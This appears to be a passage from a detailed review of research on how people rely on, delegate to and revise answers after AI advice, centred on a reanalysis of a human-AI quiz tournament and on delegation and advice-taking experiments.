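Each part of a bonus question followed the same answer-first procedure as the nitrogen question. Gor and colleagues give slightly different figures in two versions of the results, one from May 2026 and the conference paper from July 2026. The July paper may be the older text, because its appendix still has placeholder headings.

| Share of answers correct | May 2026 | July 2026 |
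|---|---|---|
| Team's initial answer | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| The team's initial answer or at least one AI | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The third row shows the score a team would get if it always knew which AI to believe. The teams scored higher because they sometimes had the right answer when neither AI did.

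The teams even scored slightly higher than the fourth row, which is the most anyone could score by choosing among the three answers on offer. Gor and colleagues report that teams reached a correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had been right at first. This must be a share of all cases. If it were a share of only the cases where everyone was wrong, it would add only one point to the score, and the teams could have made only about eight bad choices in the whole tournament, far fewer than the study reports. So the teams seem to have gained about five and a half points with new answers and lost about five by choosing badly among the answers they had.

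Some of the new answers probably came from the AIs' explanations, which could mention the right answer even when the AI gave a different one. Others may only appear new because of how answers were marked. Human judges generally checked the answers, but Gor and colleagues used an automatic answer-matching program, PEDANTS, for the AIs. If PEDANTS rejected an AI's oddly worded answer and a judge accepted the same answer from the team, the team would appear to have found a new answer.

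The initial answers may also understate what the teams knew. These answers earned no points, and the players knew that AI help was coming, so they had little reason to work hard on a difficult question. In 50.7% of cases, the team had no initial answer or wasn't confident in it. A control group playing for points without AI would have given a fairer measure of human-alone accuracy.

The AI-alone figure is low for a different reason. Gor and colleagues put individual agents' accuracy between 30% and 80%, so the best agent alone may have come close to the teams' 81.7%. Few teams could have copied its answers, because only one team at a time could draft it in the in-person rounds. An employer who can buy the best system for everyone would care more about how the teams compare with the best agent than with a randomly picked one.

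### How often teams made the wrong choice

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, and conclude that the teams were appropriately cautious but sometimes too reluctant to follow the AIs. They also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time and kept their own correct answer 98.0% of the time. If both pairs of figures covered the same cases, under-reliance would be 5.6% and over-reliance 2.0%.

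The difference comes partly from the denominators. The appendix gives the number of cases behind each rate, from which the number of errors follows:

| Situation | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance**, all cases | 39 of 998 | 3.9% |
| Team confident in its wrong answer | 30 of 178 | 16.9% |
| Team unsure or without an answer | 9 of 820 | 1.1% |
| One AI backs the team's wrong answer | 20 of 31 | 64.5% |
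| **Over-reliance**, all cases | 11 of 666 | 1.7% |
| The two AIs agree with each other | 0 of 421 | 0.0% |
| The two AIs disagree | 11 of 245 | 4.5% |
| Neither AI backs the team's correct answer | 8 of 62 | 12.9% |

The two totals add up to 1,664, but the study has only 1,440 adoption decisions. The initial answer was wrong in 57.2% of those decisions, or about 824, so 998 is too many even if the AIs had always been right.

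The figure of 1,440 bonus parts is also puzzling. Twenty-four games with 20 three-part bonuses each would produce that many if teams had earned them all. But 387 responses to toss-ups could have earned at most 387 bonuses, or 1,161 parts. Perhaps the moderators read some bonuses that no team had earned.

Under-reliance is better measured as a share of the cases where the team was wrong and an AI was right. The accuracy figures imply about 553 such cases (81.2% − 42.8% = 38.4% of 1,440), so 39 errors give a rate of about 7%. A chart in the July paper supports this rate. Its labels are a hundred times too large ("700.4%"), but its counts work out at 36 errors in 514 cases, which is also 7.0%.

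Over-reliance also looks more common when the rate excludes cases where the AIs could not have misled the team. In nearly all of the 421 cases where the AIs agreed with each other, they also agreed with the team's correct answer. Without these cases, the rate is about 4.5%.

So the teams missed about 7% of their chances to use a correct AI answer and gave up about 4.5% of the correct answers that at least one AI contradicted. These are still good results, and the teams made more under-reliance errors overall. But the two rates are closer in proportion than 3.9% and 1.7%, and when a team was correct but neither AI supported its answer, the team gave it up about one time in eight.

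The under-reliance rate was low mainly because teams that were unsure or had no answer adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The study takes its title from one team's habit of saying "AI, take the wheel" when it did this. When teams were confident and wrong, they failed to switch in about one case in six. This figure is more informative about how experts treat advice that contradicts them.

Neither rate covers a team that starts without an answer and then picks the wrong AI. The team switched, so it didn't under-rely in Gor and colleagues' sense, and it had no correct answer to give up. When players didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to trust, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time, so they made this error in about one case in six. Choosing between two advisers can matter more than deciding whether to take advice.

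Teams stuck to a wrong answer in 39 cases and gave up a right one in 11. This suggests overconfidence, though Carroll's article describes the study as finding that people believe in themselves less than they should.

### When one or both AIs agreed

Teams made errors most often when one AI backed their wrong answer and the other AI was right. They kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, and in 81.0% of those where they were confident. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The 64.5% comes from 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about four in five. The July paper's text gives 60.7%, but its chart shows 18 of 25 cases, or 72%.

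I don't think these cases show much bias. The team and one AI had reached the same answer and only the other AI disagreed, so keeping the answer was reasonable. According to the chart in the July paper, when exactly one AI agreed with the team, the team was right in 184 cases, and it was wrong while the other AI was right in 25. Keeping the shared answer was therefore the better choice in 88% of these 209 cases. The teams did slightly better than if they had always kept it, because they gave up only three of the 184 correct answers and moved away from seven of the 25 wrong ones. Their 72% failure rate on the 25 cases is compatible with good judgment over all 209.

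Gor and colleagues also write that over-reliance rises above 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer, but their own counts contradict this. The May version has no over-reliance errors when the AIs agreed, and the July chart has none in the seven cases where both AIs agreed on a wrong answer and the team was right. The rates above 10% come from cases where the team was right and neither AI agreed with it, and all of those errors occurred when the AIs also disagreed with each other. One of QANTA's examples fits this pattern. The correct answer was Luxembourg City, the AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had discussed Luxembourg switched to one of the AIs' suggestions.

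Agreement between the AIs was also the most common reason for revising an answer. An experienced quiz player on the research team watched the recordings and noted what each quiz team seemed to base its decisions on. In 55% of the revisions in this analysis, the team followed an answer that both AIs had given, and that answer was right every time.

That perfect score comes almost entirely from how the researchers selected the cases. They left out every revision where neither the team's initial answer nor any AI answer was correct, including those where a team replaced its own wrong answer with a wrong one that both AIs gave. Teams could then fail only by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one that the AIs shared. The July chart has only seven cases where that could have happened, and the teams correctly kept their own answer in all seven. The 100% therefore doesn't show that two AIs are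 always right when they agree. Many of these AIs used the same or closely related language models, so they may well have made some of the same mistakes.

### Confidence scores and explanations

In the other 307 revisions, the team had to choose between conflicting answers. The May version gives the reasons and how often each led to a correct final answer:

| What the team went by | Decisions | Correct |
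|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| Nothing identifiable | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| A confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence scores are close to useless when answers conflict. That may be true, but the figure they give is 6 correct decisions out of 11. Teams probably fell back on the scores when they knew nothing about the subject and neither explanation helped, so these may also have been the hardest questions. A better test would check how often the more confident AI was right across all disagreements, whatever the team did.

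The confidence scores are probably hard to compare because the systems produced them in different ways. Among the buzzer programs, one based its confidence on a vote among several models, and another adjusted for how much of the question was still to come. On the bonus questions, some programs asked a language model for a number, while others used a separate model to calibrate it. Even if two systems were both fairly well calibrated on familiar questions, a score of 90% could correspond to different accuracy for each on questions written to fool them.

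Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations, such as length, use of quotation marks and overlap with the wording of the question. GPT-4o scored the explanations on eight of these, including how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the players chose.

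GPT-4o's ratings of question understanding (76%), use of evidence (74%) and coherence (72%) best predicted whether an AI answer was correct. The players' choices were more closely linked to surface features. Quotation marks predicted those choices 70% of the time, similarity to the question's wording 66% and shared words 63%. Gor and colleagues infer that people trust explanations for the wrong reasons.

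This comparison is weaker than it looks. The figures for players' choices come from only 90 decisions, so each has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 57 features, about three would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The AIs were right about 59% of the time, so always predicting "correct" would do fairly well. GPT-4o may often have been able to produce the correct answer itself. If so, its rating of "question understanding" partly reflects whether the AI's answer was right, which the players were still trying to find out.

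Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was among the better predictors of both. In one online game, Magicarp agreed with the players at 95% confidence and a second AI gave a different answer at 80%. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the second AI had pointed to the text of the question. The team switched and was right. Gor and colleagues report that such explanations made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign the explanations at random, though, and an AI that can cite a relevant clue is probably more likely to be right, so the players may have been responding to the quality of the answer as much as to the explanation.

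### Whether teams improved

The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one in 27.1% of cases at the start and 75.0% at the end, or 87.5% in the July paper. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that the players learned to tell good AI answers from bad ones, since blind deference would keep the rate near 50%.

The starting figure of 27.1% is oddly low, much worse than the roughly 50% that players would have got by picking an AI by coin toss. The first round may have had few such cases or an especially misleading theme. Each round had its own theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, and teams drafted new AIs as they went along, so later rounds may have been easier or had better AI teammates. Players very likely did learn something, as the draft picks suggest, but these figures can't separate learning from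 the change of questions and teammates. Repeating an early theme in a late round would have helped to separate them.

Gor and colleagues report that strong quiz teams tended to ignore correct AI advice, weak teams tended to accept wrong advice, and middling teams had the best balance. In the appendix, however, they write that high-skill players had better-calibrated trust than low-skill players. There were only nine teams, so a couple of unusual ones could produce either pattern. The comparison is also harder to interpret because weaker teams chose their AIs first and may have had better advice to follow.

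### The five design principles

Gor and colleagues draw five recommendations for people who build AI systems:

1. Let users switch an AI on or off by topic and difficulty, instead of only on or off altogether.
2. Put the confidence scores of different models on a common scale.
3. Show users where the AI has succeeded and failed so far, broken down by subject.
4. Point out when the AI is confident about a subject that the user usually struggles with.
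5. Have explanations refer to specific evidence in the question.

They didn't test any of these, and some have better evidence than others. The first has reasonable support, because teams muted AIs more on some topics than others, and a switch that silenced an AI only on music would have let them keep it for history. The second is sensible however one interprets the 11 decisions. The third would give players a record that they were already trying to keep in their heads. The fourth depends on the second, because until the confidence scores are reliable, drawing attention to a confident AI on a subject the user knows little about could persuade more people to accept wrong answers. The fifth rests mainly on the correlations with explanation features and the 12% difference, so it needs a randomised test.

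### How far the results apply

This study was observational, so the researchers didn't vary the confidence scores or the explanations, and they acknowledge that they can't establish what caused the players' decisions. The sample was also small and included insiders. QANTA's list of prize-winning players includes a co-author of the study and two of its question writers. They knew more about the project than an ordinary participant would, though they may never have faced their own questions.

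The AIs are old by late-2026 standards. Gor and colleagues list GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models, but only the buzzer programs used those two. The programs that advised teams on bonus questions used GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Cohere's Command-R and several smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. Every adoption figure therefore describes experts with fairly weak advisers, on questions that people had written to exploit AI's weaknesses. A stronger AI would be right more often when it contradicted the players, so experts who kept their own answers as readily as these did would lose more by doing so.

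Gor and colleagues expect AI to lag further behind on images, which may give human players back some of their advantage. TRAILS, a research institute that co-sponsors the competition, announced in *QANTA 2026* that the next tournament would be held on June 27–28, 2026, with photographs, diagrams and maps among the clues. QANTA's *Rules Overview* for that event still includes muting and also refers to "AI delegation modes" for live play.

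## How do people decide to let an AI answer before seeing what it says?

A person deciding whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer can only compare how likely they think the AI is to get the question right with how likely they think they are to get it right themselves. Quiz players who muted an AI teammate had to make this comparison for questions they hadn't heard yet. Experiments suggest that people often misjudge both chances.

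### What a good delegation rule requires

If a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, a person should delegate whenever the AI is more likely to be right on that question. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose an AI is right 77% of the time on easy and hard questions alike, while a person is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 49% on the hard half. The person's average is only 72%, but they should delegate only the hard questions.

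| Questions the person delegates | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| All | 77% |
| A random half | 74.5% |
| The hard half | 86% |

The person gains a lot by delegating the right questions, but someone who can't tell which ones are hard would do better to delegate everything. The gain also shrinks if the AI is also less accurate on the hard questions. If it were right on 94% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, its average would still be 77%, but delegating the hard half would bring overall accuracy to only 77.5%.

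The rule changes when some mistakes cost more than others. Say a correct answer is worth £10. The person's own mistakes cost £5, because a colleague catches them, while the AI's mistakes cost £20, because nobody checks. If *p* is the person's chance of being right and *q* is the AI's, then

value of answering = 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

value of delegating = 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*)

A person with a 60% chance of being right can expect £4 from answering, so delegating pays only if the AI's chance is above 80%. But if working out the answer takes £3 worth of the person's time, the AI needs only a 70% chance. People do seem to take risk into account. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), an experiment on deepfake detection with 400 people, participants adjusted how much they depended on the AI according to both its results and the risk they perceived.

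In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) recommend a simpler rule, that people should answer when they are certain and delegate when they aren't. They argue that handing over a task you can't do never makes the result worse, however bad the other party is. That is true if you have no chance of getting it right, but a person who is 50% sure shouldn't delegate to an AI that gets such questions right 40% of the time. The rule is attractive because it requires people to know only their own ability.

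### How well people know their own ability

In 2018, Fügener and colleagues had 449 online workers classify 100 photographs, choosing among ten categories for each. The image classifier GoogLeNet Inception v3 scored 77.0% alone, and people without the AI scored 71.7%. People who knew the AI's overall accuracy and could delegate any photograph to it scored 74.0%. Their improvement over people without the AI was not statistically significant, and they would have scored three points higher by delegating every photograph.

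Participants delegated more often as difficulty rose, but only on photographs that at least 70% of people could classify. On harder photographs, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4.

| Condition | Photographs delegated | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
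| Advice to delegate unless certain | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation unless certain | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Even with automatic delegation, the teams did no better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of *metaknowledge*, the ability to tell what one knows from what one doesn't. On hard photographs, people's certainty was almost unrelated to how many of them got the photograph right.

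People did have some sense of when they were right, though. On the photographs that people in the free-choice group kept, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty rating and 87% at the highest. Another part of the problem was that people who delegated the photographs they found hard were giving the AI many that were also harder for it. Fügener and colleagues calculate that a perfect division of the work would have scored 89.9%, which implies that the AI was right on about 64% of the photographs a typical person got wrong, compared with about 82% of those the person got right.

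Fügener and colleagues also argue that their participants weren't reluctant to use the AI, since they delegated what they felt least sure about and delegated more when advised to. The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers suspect that some people under automatic delegation claimed to be certain to keep control. In a third experiment, in 2021, participants got only about 54% right and still delegated just 12% of the photographs, although delegating all of them would have scored 77%. Seeing the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph made no difference. Some of these participants may have been careless, as the lowest scores were below the 10% expected from guessing.

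A later paper, *Knowing (Not) to Know*, treats delegation as *metacognitive control*, which is what people do about their own thinking. It separates this from *monitoring*, which is judging how well that thinking is going. Fügener and colleagues' participants had trouble with monitoring on the hard photographs. But they also kept many photographs they had marked as uncertain instead of delegating them, and better monitoring alone wouldn't have fixed that.

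People may delegate better when they have information about both the task and the AI. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 240 people predicted incomes or delegated the predictions to an AI. Some saw how incomes varied with characteristics such as occupation, some saw how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, and some saw both. The information about incomes made people delegate less, and the information about the AI made them delegate more. Only the two together significantly improved the combined accuracy of the people and the AI.

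### Spillover from one task to another

Judging whether an AI will do a task well is harder when the same system does many kinds of work. In a pre-registered experiment, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024, *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*) tested whether people judge such a system separately on each task. They drew on *choice independence*, a principle from decision theory. Applied to delegation, it means that an AI's mistakes on one task shouldn't affect whether people delegate another, unless those mistakes reveal something about the other task.

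The 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. The formulas were

Meemmaseed: water = 40 + 0.1 × sunshine + 0.9 × wind + random error

Vussanut: water = 40 + 0.15 × sunshine + 0.55 × temperature − 0.3 × wind + random error

Participants didn't see the formulas. They learned that wind mattered most for Meemmaseed, the easy crop, and that they could ignore temperature, but they got no help with Vussanut. They studied 20 past rounds, which included the AI's predictions and errors, and made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten paid rounds, they predicted the water needs of both crops, then decided for each crop whether to replace their prediction with the AI's, which they hadn't seen. They could earn 35 coins for a perfect prediction and lost one coin for each unit of error.

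The simulated AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or had an additional flaw on one of them. Erlei and colleagues also varied the size and frequency of the errors. In some conditions, the random error was small but present in every round, and a flawed AI made large mistakes half the time. In the others, the random error was large but appeared in only a fifth of the rounds, and a flawed AI made moderate mistakes every time.

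The table shows how often people delegated a crop on which the AI was as good as possible:

| Crop | Random error | AI also good on the other crop | AI flawed on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

When the AI was bad at the hard crop, people delegated the easy one less, by 11 points under both types of random error. But flaws on the easy crop didn't significantly change delegation of the hard crop in one condition and increased it in the other, which Erlei and colleagues hadn't expected. Perhaps the AI's success with one crop stood out more when it was always somewhat wrong about the other.

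These participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the crop in question, so they had little to learn from its record on the other crop, though it isn't always a mistake to draw conclusions from one task about another, especially when both involve watering crops. With large, rare random errors, the AI's flaws on the hard crop did not significantly affect people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy one, but people still delegated the easy crop less.

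A general unwillingness to delegate hurt performance more than the spillover did. Even when the AI was good at both crops, people delegated only about half of their easy predictions, although their own predictions were off by 8 to 9 units on average and the AI's by about 2.5. When the AI was flawed on the easy crop, people were better at judging whether to rely on it. Those who could outperform it delegated only 10–20% of the time, compared with about 55% for those who couldn't. On the hard crop, flaws in the AI reduced delegation whether or not people could outperform it. As with the photographs, people seemed to know less about their own ability when the task was hard.

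Biswas and colleagues studied spillover between tasks that were much less alike. Their 240 participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in varying orders. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to the AI, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

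People who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Part of this could come from people who rate everything generously. People with a stronger general tendency to trust automation started out more optimistic about the AI, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale. But when the analysis left out people's own ratings, the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted their next starting opinion. Personality can't explain that link because the task order was random.

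Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. If some AIs are better than others across the board, an AI's success with pictures is some evidence, though weak, that it will do well on grammar. But users who first try an AI on its best task may then delegate too much to it on its worst. This mistake is easy to make with a chatbot that does many jobs in the same window.

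### Learning from an AI's track record

Within a task, participants in Biswas and colleagues' study changed their opinions in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Someone whose expectation should drop from 70% to 58% after two failures would drop only to about 64%.

Over a short task, the delay can make people badly misjudge the AI's accuracy. Suppose someone begins the grammar questions as if they had seen the AI get 8 out of 10 right, and then sees it get 3 out of 10 right. They should now expect it to be right 55% of the time (11 out of 20). If they updated half as fast, they would still expect about 67%, more than double the AI's real accuracy.

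The half-speed estimate depends on how the researchers worked out each person's imaginary track record, which they did by asking people in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The estimate therefore means that people's beliefs moved about half as far as they had predicted. They may have been slow to learn, or have overestimated how much one answer would affect them. Many of the answers to these hypothetical questions failed quality checks, and the strictest analysis kept fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Noise in the remaining answers could also make people look slower than they were, though less strict analyses gave similar results.

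People did act on their beliefs. Rating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main driver, but the difference between the two effects could be chance. A person following the delegation rule would give both beliefs about equal weight, so participants were considering roughly the right things, but their beliefs about the AI were often wrong.

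Some mistakes also affect trust more than others. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people tried to spot deepfakes with AI advice. The researchers' computational model indicated that people's willingness to agree with the AI changed over time, depending on how good they expected it to be. In the simplest models of this kind, trust moves by a fixed fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome, so a mistake lowers trust more when people expected the AI to do well. If the fraction is one tenth, a single failure lowers an expectation of 90% to 81%, but an expectation of 50% only to 45%.

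According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five badly calibrated predictions, especially confident wrong ones, reduced people's trust in an AI over many later interactions. When the problem affected only one type of input, people lost trust in the AI for that type. So people can learn where an AI is weak if its failures follow a pattern they can see.

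People's reaction to an AI mistake also depends on whether it made their own answer worse. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who had become less accurate by moving their estimate towards the AI's gave its advice less weight on the next question. The study looked at adoption, but the reaction could be stronger in delegation, where every AI mistake becomes the person's final answer.

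In most of these experiments, people learned how well the AI had done whether or not they had used it. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops delegating usually stops seeing the AI's answers too, so they cannot find out whether it was better than they thought.

### When the AI's quality changes

An AI's full track record is the best guide only if its accuracy stays the same. Peters and Scharlau's simulated AI got steadily worse during the middle third of the images and then recovered. Someone who kept a perfect tally would estimate its accuracy at 75% by the end of the bad stretch, when it had fallen to 45%. At the end of the experiment, they would estimate 80%, although the AI was back at 90%. People using an AI that may change, for example after a software update, should give more weight to recent answers, though they then risk overreacting to a run of bad luck.

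Participants' reported trust hardly changed when the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, and fell only after the later drops. Even when they trusted the AI less, they could still recognise and use good advice because they saw each answer. Someone who must decide whether to delegate before seeing the answer can't do this, and might keep avoiding an AI that has improved.

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would help. Half of the participants read beforehand that people can often spot the AI's errors, so they should use it cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The measured difference between the groups was tiny. With AI advice, the warned group's ability to tell the image categories apart improved by 0.85 on the *d′* scale from signal detection, and the other group's by 0.89, with largely overlapping margins of error. The researchers write in the abstract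 that this sceptical instruction made performance worse, but in their discussion they describe the result more accurately as no change with a slight negative tendency.

The warned group gained a little less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5) and was hardly better protected against wrong advice. Results favoured the warning in only one of the four versions of the experiment. Peters and Scharlau compare the warning to the disclaimers on chatbots, and suggest that a reminder that stays on screen might work better than one people read only at the start. People can't tell from a general warning which answers are wrong, so there was little reason to expect it to help them choose which ones to follow.

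### Letting the system decide who answers

Designers can avoid relying on people's self-knowledge by having the AI choose which cases to pass to a human. Fügener and colleagues simulated this with their photographs. The AI kept those where its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average human accuracy, and passed on the rest. Team accuracy reached 87.0%, compared with 74.0% when people did the delegating, and only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs scored below the AI alone. With blurrier photographs, the AI alone scored 54% and people alone 48%, but the best threshold still gave about 63%. *Learning to defer* replaces the single cut-off with a system trained on past human and AI answers to predict which cases each is likely to get right. Such a system needs records of human answers and has to keep up as the people or the cases change. Letting the AI delegate also takes control away from the person,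 as Fügener and colleagues acknowledge. Their 87% also comes from people who classified all 100 photographs, easy and hard. People who saw only the photographs the AI passed on might be more careful with them, or get tired of them.

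## When do people change their own answer after seeing the AI's?

Someone who has seen the AI's answer no longer has to guess how well the AI will do on the question. They can keep their own answer, take the AI's or, if the answer is a number or a degree of confidence, settle somewhere in between. Their choice depends partly on the advice and partly on factors unrelated to its quality, such as whether an employer can see them change their mind.

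### Whether to move, and how far

The usual measure of revision is weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. Fu and Hanaki (2024) used it in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* with students at the University of Osaka. The students read Japanese news articles and estimated how much of each one was written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an older language model. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another person and could revise their own.

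The measure works poorly when the initial answer and the advice are close. A student who says 50%, sees advice of 52% and changes to 60% after rereading the article gets a weight of 5. If the advice matches the initial answer exactly, the weight is undefined, and Fu and Hanaki had to drop 116 such cases. Researchers also limit extreme values in different ways, so averages from different studies aren't always comparable.

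The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way to the AI's answer, or that six people in ten ignored the advice and the other four moved 75% of the way (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits revision into *activation*, where a person decides whether to use the advice, and *integration*, where they decide how far to move.

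Their first experiments had 436 participants, who answered two-choice questions by placing a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider again. A move of at least 3.5% of the slider's length counted as activation. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, but everyone's advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants with some random variation added.

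| Task | Moved, "human" advice | Moved, "AI" advice | Accuracy gain, "human" | Accuracy gain, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Guessing someone's income | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

Participants thought an AI would do better than the average person on every task except sarcasm, which was also the only task where they used advice less when it was labelled "AI". Among participants who changed their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in weight of advice between the two labels. They concluded that the source of advice affects whether people use it, but not how far they change their answers.

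The evidence on how far people move toward the advice is weaker than the evidence on whether they move at all. The outcome in the regression for the second step was how much surer people became of their original answer. Someone who takes AI advice more seriously will become surer when it agrees with them and less sure when it doesn't, so the two effects could cancel out. Fu and Hanaki tested the two-step account on their own data and found that the source of the advice affected both steps. They also found that people were more likely to move when the advice was far from their initial answer, but that those who moved went a smaller fraction of the way.

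Whether people used advice depended more on their confidence in their own answer than on whether they thought humans or AI were better at the task. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in initial confidence cut the odds of using the advice by about 44%. An equal increase in the belief that the adviser's type (human or AI) was better at the task raised the odds by about 28%. The second effect may not generalize, since it disappeared or reversed when the researchers described the advice on paintings as 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%.

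Thirty-seven dermatologists judged from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion, this time with advice from a real image classifier. The label made no difference, and they used the advice about 30% of the time under either one. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%, still below the advice's 83%. The more experienced dermatologists used the advice less.

People don't always have an answer to revise. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show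 whether access to an AI does harm overall. They do show an influence that weight of advice leaves out, because someone who would have said "I don't know" has no initial estimate to put in the formula.

### Does answering first protect people?

If people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, they should be less likely to accept its mistakes without thinking. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using pairs of photographs that showed either the same man or two different men. The AI, a face-recognition model called FaceNet, was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

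In the main comparison, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and 40 in an answer-first condition, where they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their initial answer. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Answer first |
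|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong, against correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, in line with wrong advice they saw | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong, same mistake as the AI, advice not shown | – | 1.9% |

On the pairs that the AI got right, people who answered before seeing its advice were correct about 96% of the time, against 94% for people who saw the advice from the start (an odds ratio of 1.48). Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also makes people reject more correct advice. The table doesn't support the second conclusion. People who answered first did accept only 59% of the correct advice they saw, while the other group agreed with 94% of it. But those who answered first saw correct advice only when they had already made a mistake, whereas the other group would have given the same answer as the AI on most pairs anyway.

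The benefit is doubtful too. The 2.1% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer. In the answer-first condition, people made the AI's mistake on their own in 1.9% of decisions. With those included, the fair comparison is 2.1% with 2.8%. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people who answered first ended up wrong 38% of the time, compared with 28% for people who saw the advice from the start. Initial answers on these pairs were wrong 26% of the time, so wrong advice seems to have caused more errors when people saw it after answering. However, the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, and a different nine could easily change the result.

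The participants were fairly good at telling when the AI was right. When it contradicted them, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong.

Letting people ask for advice didn't improve accuracy either. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so on 26.5% of the face pairs. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably because they were undecided. In a third experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They agreed with the AI less often when they asked for the score, which suggests that they already doubted the verdict.

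Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Tejeda and colleagues found similar accuracy in both designs, but Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when they saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis. Asking people to answer first may still be worthwhile because it records what they thought before seeing the advice, but it doesn't reliably protect them from wrong advice.

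Contradictory advice can also affect people who don't change their answer. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment with 440 people. AI advice that disagreed with participants was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected it. People who keep their original answer have a weight of advice of 0, and that score would not show their lower confidence.

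### Estimating reliance without an initial answer

When the AI's recommendation is on screen from the start, researchers can still estimate how often people switch to it by comparing their answers with the answers they give without the AI. Tejeda and colleagues did this with a cognitive model of how people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories.

The model estimates both the chance that a person would get a picture right alone and whether their confidence would have been low, medium or high. It then fits a separate switching rate for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's version.

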